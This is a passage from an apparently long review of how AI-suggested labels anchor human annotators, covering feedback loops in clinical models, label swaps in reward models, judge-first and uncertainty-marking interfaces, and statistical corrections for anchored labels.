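After three rounds, 9 per cent of the error would remain with the pathology study's weight of 0.44, and 34 per cent with the radiotherapy study's 0.70. In this simplified case, anchoring slows the model's improvement but does not stop it.

Accepting or rejecting a label can have a more lasting effect. In the example with five annotators, the majority accepts the model's wrong label 94 per cent of the time. A model trained on that label will tend to repeat the mistake, and the next annotators who see it will tend to accept it too.

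*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated an extreme version of this loop using intensive care records. In the scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors stop trying to cure the patient, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct, and the death goes into the data for the next version of the model. When the simulated doctors always followed the model, its rate of false alarms rose with each update.

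The model's AUC, a standard test score, hardly changed in the meantime. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The false alarms moved the cut-off above which the model predicted death, but the model still ranked the patients by risk in much the same order.

A second simulation, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), varied how many of the model's errors entered the data. One model had a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, and half of its false alarms became labels. It deteriorated less than a model with a rate of 10 per cent, all of whose false alarms became labels, even though the number of wrong labels was about the same at first. The difference was that the program corrected a random half of the first model's errors, including some that the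 model was very confident about, while the second model's higher cut-off removed only the less confident errors.

This suggests that human checking can help more than the number of errors it removes would indicate. Real reviewers don't catch errors at random, though, and the benefit will be smaller if they mainly miss errors that a confident model makes look plausible. Neither simulation involved people, and the labels became wrong because treatment changed patients' outcomes, not because of anchoring.

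### Swapped labels in a reward model

A rater who follows an AI's wrong verdict on two answers gives the reward model a reversed training label. Wu tested whether people notice swapped choices, and also measured how such reversals affect reward models. In a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, a program swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of cases, and Wu trained new reward models on the altered data. The swaps did not come from anchored raters.

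Wu measured the strength of the signal as the average lead, in points, that a reward model gave the preferred answer on 8,552 test comparisons with their original labels. By Wu's estimate, the lead halved when 16.3 per cent of the labels were wrong for a small model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6 per cent were wrong for a larger one with 2 billion. For the small model, accuracy on the test comparisons barely registered the first errors:

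| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test comparisons on which the model's choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 20 per cent of labels swapped, by which point its average lead had more than halved, accuracy was down by only 2.5 points.

The reward model's formula helps explain why. If people would choose the better answer with probability P, and a share s of labels gets swapped at random, the data will show that answer as preferred with probability

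½ + (1 − 2s) · (P − ½)

If 95 per cent of people prefer one answer and 20 per cent of labels are swapped, the preference in the data falls to 77 per cent, and the score difference that fits it falls from 2.9 points to 1.2. A narrower preference of 60 per cent becomes 56 per cent, and the difference falls from 0.4 points to 0.2. The preferred answer still scores higher in both cases. Accuracy depends only on that ordering, so with unlimited data it would not change until half the labels were wrong.

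With limited data, chance can reverse small leads more easily than large ones. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, the small model changed its choice on 11 per cent of the test comparisons. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6 per cent must have gone from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right. A nearly stable accuracy score can therefore hide this many changes, though some of these choices would probably have changed in any retraining.

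*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a clearer loss on RewardBench, a common test for reward models. Average accuracy fell from 84.3 per cent to 80.4 when a quarter of the training labels were random, and to 75.7 when half were. Randomising labels adds less noise than swapping the same share, since some random labels are right by chance. Accuracy held up well on safety questions but fell more on reasoning questions. Systematically shifting the labels along the rating scale did little harm, which suggests that an anchor matters less if it moves all ratings the same way than if it favours particular answers.

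The lost signal affects what a language model produces. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the damaged reward models to pick the best answers and scored those picks with the undamaged one. Picking the best of the 64 normally raised the score by 0.335 points, but when half the reward model's training labels were wrong, its picks scored no better than random ones. The damaged model still scored its picks higher as the number of candidates grew, so anyone relying on those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

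With half the labels swapped, the training data contained no information about which answer people preferred, but the small model still tended to score longer answers higher.

Errors on close calls did the most damage. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30 per cent of pairs with the largest score differences or the 30 per cent with the smallest. Reversing the clear cases left most of the signal intact and changed the small model's choice on 23 per cent of test comparisons. Reversing the close ones removed nearly all the signal and changed the model's choice on 40 per cent, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong.

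Wu's explanation is that close pairs provide much of what a reward model learns. The formula partly supports this. A correctly labelled pair changes the model with strength 1 − σ(d), where d is the lead that the model already gives the preferred answer. The strength falls from about 0.5 when there is almost no lead to about 0.05 when the lead is three points, because the model has little left to learn from the pair. If the close pairs have the wrong labels, much of the remaining training pushes the model in the wrong direction.

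But the same formula gives a reversed clear case a strength of 0.95, so one might expect those errors to do even more harm. Perhaps the remaining pairs contain enough similar examples to outweigh them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, so it is less certain than the result.

Anchored raters would probably make many of their errors on close calls, where an AI's verdict can sway them most. Their errors would also favour whatever the AI favours, such as confident answers, and the reward model would learn the same preference. Randomly swapping labels weakens a preference without replacing it with another, so Wu's halving points may overstate how many anchored labels a reward model can tolerate.

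The figures may not apply to commercial systems for other reasons. The larger model tolerated about twice as many swaps, and many reward models in use are larger still. The original labels also already contained many errors, since the dataset's researchers and annotators had agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons. The total share of wrong labels at each halving point was therefore probably higher than the share Wu swapped.

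## Interfaces designed to reduce anchoring

A labelling tool can change when people see the model's output, what they know about it, how long they look at it, what the screen shows and how much work a correction takes. Researchers have proposed remedies of all these kinds but have tested many of them only on decisions made with AI advice, where a remedy is judged by whether the final answer improves. Feedback is valuable for what it adds to the model's output, so a remedy may improve decisions without doing much for feedback, or protect the data even though it leads people to ignore good advice.

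| Design | What it changes | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then see the output | When the person sees the output | Trials of decisions made with AI advice |
| Hide the source of a label | What the person knows about the label | Use in labelling, without a comparison group |
| Allow more time for doubtful predictions | How long the person looks | Trials of decisions made with AI advice |
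| Mark uncertain predictions | Where the person looks | A trial of corrected boxes |
| Show evidence without a verdict | What the output contains | A trial of factual ratings |
| Make correcting as easy as accepting | The effort of disagreeing | A trial of checked readings |

### Judging before seeing the output

The most direct remedy is to record a person's answer before showing them the model's output. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people at the moment of decision to make them think harder. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff may have to go through a checklist or consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first.

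In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the photographs. In the judge-first design, people answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the second design they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, and one condition had no AI.

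| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing also made people about 5 percentage points less accurate when the AI was right. These figures combine the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the suggestion works better than waiting for it or having to click to see it.

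According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this is mostly correlational. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, but average liking and trust did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the ordinary ones. People did find the forcing designs more complex.

Forcing may also help some annotators more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy mental effort. The rise among the rest, from 3 to 6 per cent, was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so whether forcing helps one group more depends on the measure.

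*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the judge-first design with experts, on a task much closer to labelling. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven saw an AI's confidence in each finding from the start, with a red triangle beside any finding at 60 per cent or above. The other eight marked all the findings first, then revealed the AI's output and could revise their answers.

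When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start marked the finding as present 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent in the judge-first group. The flags themselves seem to have caused much of this difference. A finding at 59 per cent confidence is about as likely to be real as one at 61 per cent, but only the second is flagged with a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the output from the start, the estimated chance of marking a finding as present rose by 24 percentage points at the cut-off for flagging.

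It also rose by 11 points in the judge-first group, although those radiologists had given almost all their answers before seeing any triangles. About 11 of the 24 points are therefore probably due to which findings happened to lie near the cut-off, and about 13 to the triangles.

The extra agreement was mostly on findings that did not need urgent care. On the findings with the most reliable reference labels, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start were right more often than the judge-first group when the AI was right (96 per cent compared with 94) and less often when it was wrong (62 per cent compared with 66). Over all findings, they were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the judge-first group. With so few radiologists, the study could not have detected small differences in accuracy.

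Earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues mention one by Green and Chen, in which answering first improved predictions only slightly, and one of Fogliato's own that found no anchoring.

### Anchoring on one's own answer

People who judge first may anchor on their own answer instead of the model's. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output. Those 70 were about 5 per cent of the answers that conflicted with it.

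The reviewers were probably too reluctant to change their answers. The AI was right on 94 per cent of findings, while the reviewers' final answers were right on 90 per cent and differed from the AI's on 11 per cent. Each finding is either present or absent, so one side was right in every disagreement, and the AI must have been right in about two thirds of them to finish 4 points ahead.

Effort is another possible reason, besides anchoring. Fogliato and colleagues point out that the second step makes radiologists reopen a case they have just finished. Confidence may matter too. The students in Baltay and colleagues' study had no medical training and also answered first, and they changed almost 10 per cent of their answers after seeing the classifier's.

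This reluctance wastes good advice when the aim is a diagnosis, but it does little harm to feedback if the team keeps the first answer, which the model's output for that item can't have influenced. A team that stores only the final answer loses some of this protection, and loses more if its annotators revise as readily as the students did.

Answers given before seeing the model's output are also better suited to a majority vote, because the same output hasn't influenced them all. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several people, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.49 for the radiologists who judged first and 0.55 for those who saw the output from the start, which is consistent with the flags drawing several people to the same answers.

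### What happens to the time saved

Requiring annotators to judge before they see a model's suggestions can cancel the time that the suggestions save. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), 18 annotators divided videos into labelled segments. Most of them worked faster when they started from a model's segments, with a median time saving of 35 per cent. Annotators who had to mark every segment before seeing the model's would lose most of that saving.

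Fogliato and colleagues did not find that judging first took longer. The median time per image was 139 seconds for the judge-first group and 152 seconds for the other group. Some radiologists took about a minute per image and others more than six, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Both groups also had to go through the same 33 findings, so seeing the AI's output early may not have saved much time. The judge-first group rated the AI's contribution to their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

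Answering before seeing the AI's answer should be more of a burden when the answer takes longer to produce. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a reference document and wrote the next reply. Writing their own reply before seeing the AI's did not protect data quality as the researchers had hoped, and participants found it too much effort. They used more of the AI's text when they saw it immediately, possibly to spare themselves the work. This suggests that answering first suits choosing between labels better than it suits writing tasks.

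### Judging first as a precaution

Some teams have annotators judge before seeing a model's labels, without having tested whether this helps. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo to label short sentences in 11 languages by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age, gender or diet. Annotators saw the model's labels only after giving their own. Gao and colleagues cite Schroeder and colleagues' results as a reason for this order, but they did not compare it with showing the model's labels first, so the project provides no evidence of how much anchoring it prevented.

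It does suggest that a model can be useful after people have answered. When annotators originally said that a sentence revealed something about the speaker, the final labels usually agreed, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes. But the annotators often missed about half of the sentences that revealed something, and the model found some of these, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

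Those figures exaggerate how much annotators miss in ordinary work, because Gao and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the model and the annotators disagreed, and had revised the guidelines in the meantime. They had used GPT-4o to find patterns for the new guidelines, which experts then reviewed. A model can therefore influence labels through the guidelines, even if annotators never see its answer for a particular sentence.

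*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes a design that shows people no verdict from the model. People make the judgements, and a language model only matches statements that mean the same thing across many answers. Dietz argues that people who check a model's verdicts under time pressure tend to approve them, while people who work without help make many mistakes. The design removes the verdict as an anchor, but the model's matching errors could still affect the scores.

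### Hiding where a label came from

Someone choosing between a person's label and a model's may favour one because of its source. Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, tried to prevent this when they labelled 1,615 claims from messages on a white supremacist forum. A human expert and a language model separately labelled each claim as factual and worth checking, factual but too unimportant to check, or not factual. When they disagreed, a second expert saw both labels in random order, without being told which came from the model, and made the final decision.

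The second expert settled 754 claims, or 47 per cent of the total. The decision matched the human label in 78 per cent of these cases and the model's in 18 per cent. This doesn't show that hiding the sources made a difference, because nobody judged the same claims with the sources visible. The expert may have preferred the human labels because they were better.

Hiding the source also leaves both labels on the screen, where they can still act as anchors. The second expert could choose the third label, which was not shown, but did so in only 27 cases. One of the two labels shown may usually have been right, or the expert may have given less thought to the third.

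Other experiments suggest that an anchor can influence people who don't know its source. Berzak and colleagues' reviewers did not know which parser's output they were checking, yet their labels favoured that parser. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, it made little difference whether the screen said that the labels came from AI.

Ocampo and colleagues' workflow reduces anchoring mainly by never showing the first expert the model's labels. Neither the expert nor the model influences the other, so their agreement is better evidence than a reviewer's acceptance of a suggestion. They can still make the same mistake, and nobody checks the claims on which they agree.

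The workflow took about half as many human judgements as full human labelling. The first expert gave 1,615 labels and the second made 754 decisions, for a total of 2,369 judgements. In full human labelling, three experts labelled every claim and a fourth settled the 73 cases that had no majority, for a total of 4,918.

Ocampo and colleagues conclude that the cheaper workflow did not reduce quality. Its labels agreed closely with the fully human set, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. But this comparison favours the workflow, because about 90 per cent of its final labels were the first expert's own, and that expert's labels also counted as one of the three votes in the fully human set. A fairer test would compare the workflow with labels from people who had no part in it.

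### More time for doubtful predictions

If people anchor because they stop adjusting too soon, extra time should weaken the effect. A team can't give every item more time, but it could allow less for predictions that are probably right and more for the others.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, developed this idea from a formula for anchoring. A person has to decide whether a student will pass or fail a class, using the facts about the student, an AI's prediction and any prior expectation. The person's odds of a pass are

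odds = (facts)^α · (prediction)^β · (prior)^γ

The first two terms are ratios measuring how much more likely the facts or the prediction would be if the person's answer were "pass" than if it were "fail". The third is the odds of a pass before the person sees either the facts or the prediction. The exponents are 1 for a rational person, and β is above 1 for a person anchored on the AI.

Suppose the prior odds are even, the facts favour "fail" by 3 to 1, and the AI predicts "pass", which favours "pass" by 2 to 1. With β = 1, the odds of a pass are 2/3, and the person answers "fail". With β = 2, the prediction counts as 4 to 1, the odds become 4/3, and the person answers "pass".

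The formula also quantifies Collins's objection that participants had good reason to trust the AI. A prediction gives odds of 85/15, or about 5.7 to 1, at the promised accuracy of 85 per cent, but only 1.5 to 1 at the real accuracy of 60 per cent in the second experiment. Since 1.5 raised to the power 4.3 is about 5.7, a rational person who believed the promised accuracy would appear to have a β of 4.3.

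In the first experiment, 47 online workers each made 36 predictions with the AI's answer on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. In eight cases, the researchers had replaced the AI's correct prediction with the wrong one. People rejected these errors 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent of the time when they had 25. They rejected only about 10 per cent of the other predictions, however long they had.

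Extra time therefore helped people catch errors, but not necessarily by weakening the anchor. Participants had to consider ten facts about each student, and 10 seconds may have been too short to do so. A group working without the AI under the same time limits would have helped separate the two explanations.

Rastogi and colleagues next worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time. If a share q of the predictions has low confidence and the average time available is T per item, then

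q · (long time) + (1 − q) · (short time) = T

They proved that the best policy gives high-confidence predictions the shortest time allowed and low-confidence predictions all the remaining time. The proof assumes that extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence predictions and never raises it on high-confidence ones. The second assumption is doubtful whenever a person could catch a high-confidence mistake by looking longer.

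The second experiment tested the policy on 479 people. The AI used seven facts about each student and participants saw ten, so they had information that the AI lacked.

| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy, all students | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, long and short times at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
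| AI, long times for low confidence | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Shifting time to the AI's low-confidence predictions had almost no effect by itself. Accuracy on the wrong ones rose only when the screen also showed that the AI's confidence was low, and even then people recovered less than a third of the accuracy they had lost by seeing the prediction. No group saw the AI's confidence and had equal time for every student, so the confidence label may account for the whole improvement.

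The policy may also have made people trust the AI too little. Participants who had only 10 seconds for high-confidence predictions, and did not see the AI's confidence, accepted 84 per cent of them, compared with 88 per cent in the groups with equal or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that people who spent most of their time on the AI's weakest predictions came to underestimate it.

Another risk is that reviewers have the least time to catch the model's confident errors. In this experiment, the AI was wrong on 30 per cent of its high-confidence predictions. People who had 25 seconds and no AI assistance judged only about 30 per cent of those students correctly, so extra time might not have helped here. It could help in tasks where confident errors are easier to see.

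### Marking uncertain predictions

Showing a model's uncertainty directs people's attention without limiting their time. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested how this affects label quality in their experiment with boxes around cars. Half of the 120 participants saw plain boxes. The others saw boxes with borders that ranged from blue, for low uncertainty about the box's position, to red, for high uncertainty. Their instructions were to pay particular attention to red boxes but to check every box.

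The coloured borders raised the average overlap with the correct boxes from 88.3 to 89.0 per cent. The detector's own boxes started at 86.9 per cent, so people improved them about one and a half times as much with the colours as without. People also took 24.8 seconds per image with the colours instead of 26.7, though this difference could be due to chance. Most of the benefit was on harder images. After adjusting for the boxes' initial quality, the researchers found a statistically significant improvement in quality on those images but not on the whole set.

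People who saw the colours edited more of the uncertain boxes. A red border shows where to look without suggesting a new position, so it doesn't create a second anchor. But the results don't show that people moved each box far enough. They might have left as much of the error in each box they edited as people who didn't see the colours, and done better overall only because they edited more of the boxes that needed it.

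However, people who saw the colours edited fewer of the blue boxes than participants without colours did. This saves effort if the detector estimates its own uncertainty accurately, but if it doesn't, a blue border can lead reviewers to overlook an error they might have caught. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues adjusted the estimates beforehand to match the detector's real errors, and they warn that a newly trained model's estimates may be misleading. They suggest sometimes explicitly asking people to review low-uncertainty boxes.

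Other ways of showing uncertainty have been less successful. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs stated the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was unsure, but the results were not significantly better than without the percentage. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested changes to language model advice, including highlighting uncertain words, adding disclaimers and removing the direct answer. These changes could reduce overreliance but could also make people ignore good advice. The experiments concerned answers to questions, so it isn't clear how the changes would affect feedback.

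### Several candidates, evidence or no suggestion

Showing several candidates could reduce anchoring on any one of them, if they differ enough. Buçinca and colleagues' AI always suggested four replacements, but all four were for the same ingredient. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient to replace, every suggestion shared that error, and people who saw the suggestions right away usually accepted the AI's choice of ingredient.

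Even opposing candidates don't reliably help. They did not significantly improve overall accuracy in Jain and colleagues' study of factual ratings or in Recchia and colleagues' early experiment.

Showing raters evidence without a verdict has better support, at least for fact-checking. In a study by Jain and colleagues, quotations from search results helped raters with difficult sentences at first, but not after more practice, so this design may be most useful for new annotators.

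Another option is to withhold suggestions that are likely to be wrong. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, when the AI made a low-confidence error, people who did not see its prediction were right 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 43.8 per cent in the best group that saw it. Withholding all low-confidence predictions would also remove the correct ones, which were about half. The experiment did not include a group that saw only high-confidence predictions, so the net effect is unknown.

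A missing suggestion can influence people too. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20 per cent of the findings just below the cut-off for a triangle, while those who judged first marked 25 per cent. The gap is small enough to be chance, and the AI's confidence was visible for these findings as well. But one would expect such a gap if people took a missing triangle as a sign that there was nothing to find. A tool that withholds suggestions should therefore show clearly whether the model is unsure or has found nothing.

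### Order, practice and the effort of disagreeing

Teams can also change how a session is organized, for example by shuffling the items in a batch. Shuffling takes almost no effort, but Pesenti and colleagues' results suggest that it would improve corrections only slightly, at least when people can see the whole item at once.

Showing people some of the model's errors at the start might make them more careful, but early errors had at most a small effect in both Beck and colleagues' experiment and the blurred-face experiment.

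Participants in both experiments had to notice the errors themselves. A practice session could instead show participants the right answer after each item, as Rastogi and colleagues' 15 practice trials did. But those trials made the AI look more accurate than it was in the main task, so practice items should be as hard for the model as the real ones.

Telling reviewers that a system has been updated might stop them from judging the new version by the old one's record, but nobody has yet isolated how this affects the quality of their corrections.

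Beck and colleagues found that people were more willing to reject outputs, whether right or wrong, when they did not have to type a correction. Removing such a requirement suits a team looking for the model's mistakes better than one that mainly wants accurate labels from a good model.

Some remedies unintentionally make disagreement harder. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could write down their reasons when they reject a confident AI output on a critical finding. This may be sensible in a clinic with an accurate AI. In labelling, it could have the same effect as the typing requirement, because accepting the output would be easier than rejecting it. Asking for a reason whether annotators accept or reject the output would avoid that imbalance, but would take longer.

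Default answers can create a similar imbalance even without a model. The form in Fogliato and colleagues' study started with every finding marked as absent, so radiologists had to change the answer only for findings they saw. This saved many clicks, because only about 7 per cent of the findings were present, but it meant that even the judge-first group began with an answer on the screen. A form that starts blank would remove this anchor but require a click for every absent finding.

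Requiring equal effort to accept or change a suggested label doesn't remove anchoring either. In Berzak and colleagues' study, reviewers could not accept a parser's label by doing nothing, but the parser's output still influenced their labels.

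## Checking for anchored feedback and correcting for it

None of these designs removes anchoring completely, so a team that shows people a model's output still needs to measure anchoring in its own data. The team can withhold the model's suggestions on some items, plant errors among the suggestions, or keep a set of items that people label without the model.

### What each check estimates

The team can check for anchored feedback by hiding the model's label on a random sample of items that it sends to the usual annotators. The model still labels these items, so the team can compare how often annotators choose its label when they can and can't see it. The difference estimates how much the suggestions influence annotators on average, but not whether that influence makes the labels better or worse. The sample has to be random, because hiding only low-confidence suggestions would mean comparing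 hard items with easy ones. It also has to be fairly large. If annotators choose the model's label on 78 per cent of hidden items, the margin of error on that figure is about 3 points with 1,000 items and 8 points with 100.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* reports a check of this kind. Eleven people labelled 1,000 random objects from each dataset, or from each broad group of classes in COCO, without seeing a proposed class. Proposals raised the share of votes for the proposed class by 17 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects and 7 points in Pascal VOC, but lowered it by 2 points in KITTI. A team that checked only one kind of object could therefore badly misjudge the effect on others. The 17 points may not all be due to anchoring, because the task without proposals also mixed the classes together, which kept annotators from falling into a rhythm of giving the same answer.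 Labelling without proposals took about twice as long, so hiding them on 5 per cent of items would add about 5 per cent to the total labelling time.

The team can also use planted errors to estimate the undercorrection and overcorrection rates. It takes items whose labels it already knows, attaches wrong suggestions to some and right ones to others, and mixes them into the ordinary work. These rates alone don't isolate anchoring, since some people would have given the same wrong label without the suggestion.

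An evaluation set labelled by people who don't see the model's output gives a direct estimate of the model's accuracy. If different people also put the same items through ordinary review, the team can see how reviewers handle the model's real errors as well as planted ones. Errors in the unaided labels make the estimate less accurate. With two classes and unaided labels that are wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the model, a model that is 80 per cent accurate would appear to be 77 per cent accurate.

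If a language model does the second check, it shouldn't see the earlier label either. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that accuracy on 219 items fell from 76 to 68 per cent when the prompt included a wrong earlier label and related details. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding a warning did not remove the effect in their test on items that an older classifier had mislabelled. With step-by-step reasoning, the model corrected 37 per cent of the errors when it didn't see the old label and 23 per cent when it did.

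### Why agreement is not enough

Agreement between assisted annotators takes less work to measure, but it can't replace any of these checks. In the earlier example with five annotators, two people who each accepted a wrong suggestion 80 per cent of the time agreed on 68 per cent of those items, and two people who each accepted it 20 per cent of the time would agree just as often.

More votes don't help either when most people make the same mistake, whatever its cause. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51 per cent of them on average, and the share missed by majority vote grew as the number of voters rose from one to seven. The students saw no suggestions,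 so their shared bias came from the rarity of the cancerous cells.

### Working back from the accepted share

Once a team knows the undercorrection and overcorrection rates, it can estimate the model's accuracy from the share of suggestions that reviewers accept. Write p for the probability that the model is right, u for the undercorrection rate and o for the overcorrection rate. Reviewers accept a suggestion either because it is right and they leave it alone, or because it is wrong and they miss the error. The accepted share is therefore

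a = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)u

Solving for p gives

p = (a − u) / (1 − o − u)

Suppose the model is right on 80 per cent of items, and reviewers accept 40 per cent of its errors and change 5 per cent of its correct labels. They then accept 84 per cent of its labels (0.76 + 0.08), which is the accuracy a team would report if it scored the model against the reviewed labels. The formula gives the true accuracy, since (0.84 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.80.

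With two classes, 12 per cent of the labels are wrong after review. In every 100 items, reviewers leave 8 of the model's 20 errors in place and change 4 of its 80 correct labels to wrong ones. With more classes the total could be higher, because a reviewer can replace one wrong label with another.

The same arithmetic can help decide where to look for wrong labels, though the formula doesn't identify them. Of the 84 accepted suggestions, 8 were wrong, or about 10 per cent. Of the 16 rejected ones, 4 were right, or 25 per cent. Having someone else label the 16 rejected items without seeing the suggestion or the first label could therefore remove up to a third of the remaining errors.

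Small mistakes in the rates can noticeably shift the estimate. The overcorrection rate matters most because most suggestions are right. In this example, a mistake of one percentage point in o shifts the estimate of p by about 1.5 points, and the same mistake in u shifts it by about 0.4. If the team measures the rates with 100 planted errors and 100 suggestions known to be right, the margin of error on p is about 7 points. Accurate unaided labels on 200 random items would give a margin of about 5.5 points without relying on planted errors. The correction is most useful when a team can measure the rates once and apply them to many batches, but that works only while the rates stay the same. The correction is also unreliable if reviewers can barely tell right suggestions from wrong ones, because 1 − o − u is then close to zero.

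### When planted errors mislead

Planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, u was 0.18 for misspelled numbers but 0.69 for errors that broke the reporting rules. Suppose a team plants only misspelled numbers, while the model's real errors all break the reporting rules. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time and o is 0.05, reviewers accept about 90 per cent of its suggestions. The formula gives an accuracy of 93 per cent, further from the true 80 per cent than the uncorrected 90 per cent.

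The formula still holds when u varies between items, provided that u is the average rate over the model's real errors. It fails when the mix of errors changes. Suppose half of a model's errors are obvious, with a u of 0.1, and half are subtle, with a u of 0.7, for an average of 0.4. A new version fixes all the obvious errors and raises accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent. Reviewers now accept 92.5 per cent of its suggestions. A team that still uses 0.4 will estimate its accuracy at 95 per cent and overestimate the improvement by half.

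Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues studied a platform where people label medical images in contests. The platform mixes in images with known answers, which it uses to give feedback and rank the contestants. Cancerous cells made up 20 per cent of the images that needed labels, and either 20 or 50 per cent of the images with known answers. People missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images when the share among the known images was 50 per cent. Reviewers might likewise become more watchful if a team plants so many errors that wrong suggestions seem common, and u would then look lower than it is in ordinary work. The experiment didn't involve suggested labels, and planted errors needn't come with feedback, so this effect is possible but not established. Planting few errors, spread through the whole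 session, would reduce the risk.

### A few independent labels among many assisted ones

A team can avoid estimating u and o by labelling a random part of the data twice, once with suggestions and once without. Suppose assisted annotators mark 30 per cent of 10,000 social media posts as adverts. Other annotators label a random 500 of those posts without suggestions. In that sample, 31 per cent of the assisted labels are "advert", compared with 26 per cent of the unaided labels. The assisted percentage is therefore about 5 points too high, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 posts is 25 per cent. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator.

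The method works even if the undercorrection rate varies from post to post. It assumes only that the 500 posts are a random sample and that the unaided labels are right on average. If the two sets of labels differ on 12 per cent of posts, the margin of error is about 3 points, compared with about 4 for the 500 unaided labels alone. The gain is modest because the assisted labels help only to the extent that they match the unaided ones. The method corrects only the total, so a team that wants to train a model on the posts still has uncorrected labels.

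### Correcting the votes on each item

Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues developed a correction for individual items from the behaviour of people who had seen suggested labels. Their method, CleverLabel, applies when several people label each image. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, found that the share of people who accept a suggestion rises almost in a straight line with the share who would have chosen that label unaided. If A is the first share and P the second,

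A = δ + (c − δ)P

where δ is the acceptance rate for a suggestion that nobody would have chosen unaided, and c, which is close to 1, is the rate for one that everybody would have chosen. This has the same form as the formula for the accepted share, with δ in place of u and c in place of 1 − o. Solving for P gives the corrected share. If 60 per cent of people accept a suggestion and c is 0.99, P is 56 per cent when δ is 0.1 but only 34 per cent when δ is 0.4. The method also assumes that people who reject a suggestion choose among the other labels as they would have done unaided.

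*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* later applied the method, and a simplified version of it, to boxes around objects. This paper shares an author with the CleverLabel paper. The simplified version multiplies the votes for the proposed class by a fixed factor and rescales the total. The table shows the average share of people who chose the proposed class. The first four rows come from Schmarje and colleagues, and the other four come from the later paper.

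| Images | Without suggestion | With suggestion | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 73.8% | 78.6% | 76.4% |
| Turkeys | 73.3% | 78.0% | 74.9% |
| Mouse bone | 73.2% | 85.0% | 82.3% |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| COCO, kitchen objects | 73.4% | 90.2% | 80.6% |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| KITTI, street scenes | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

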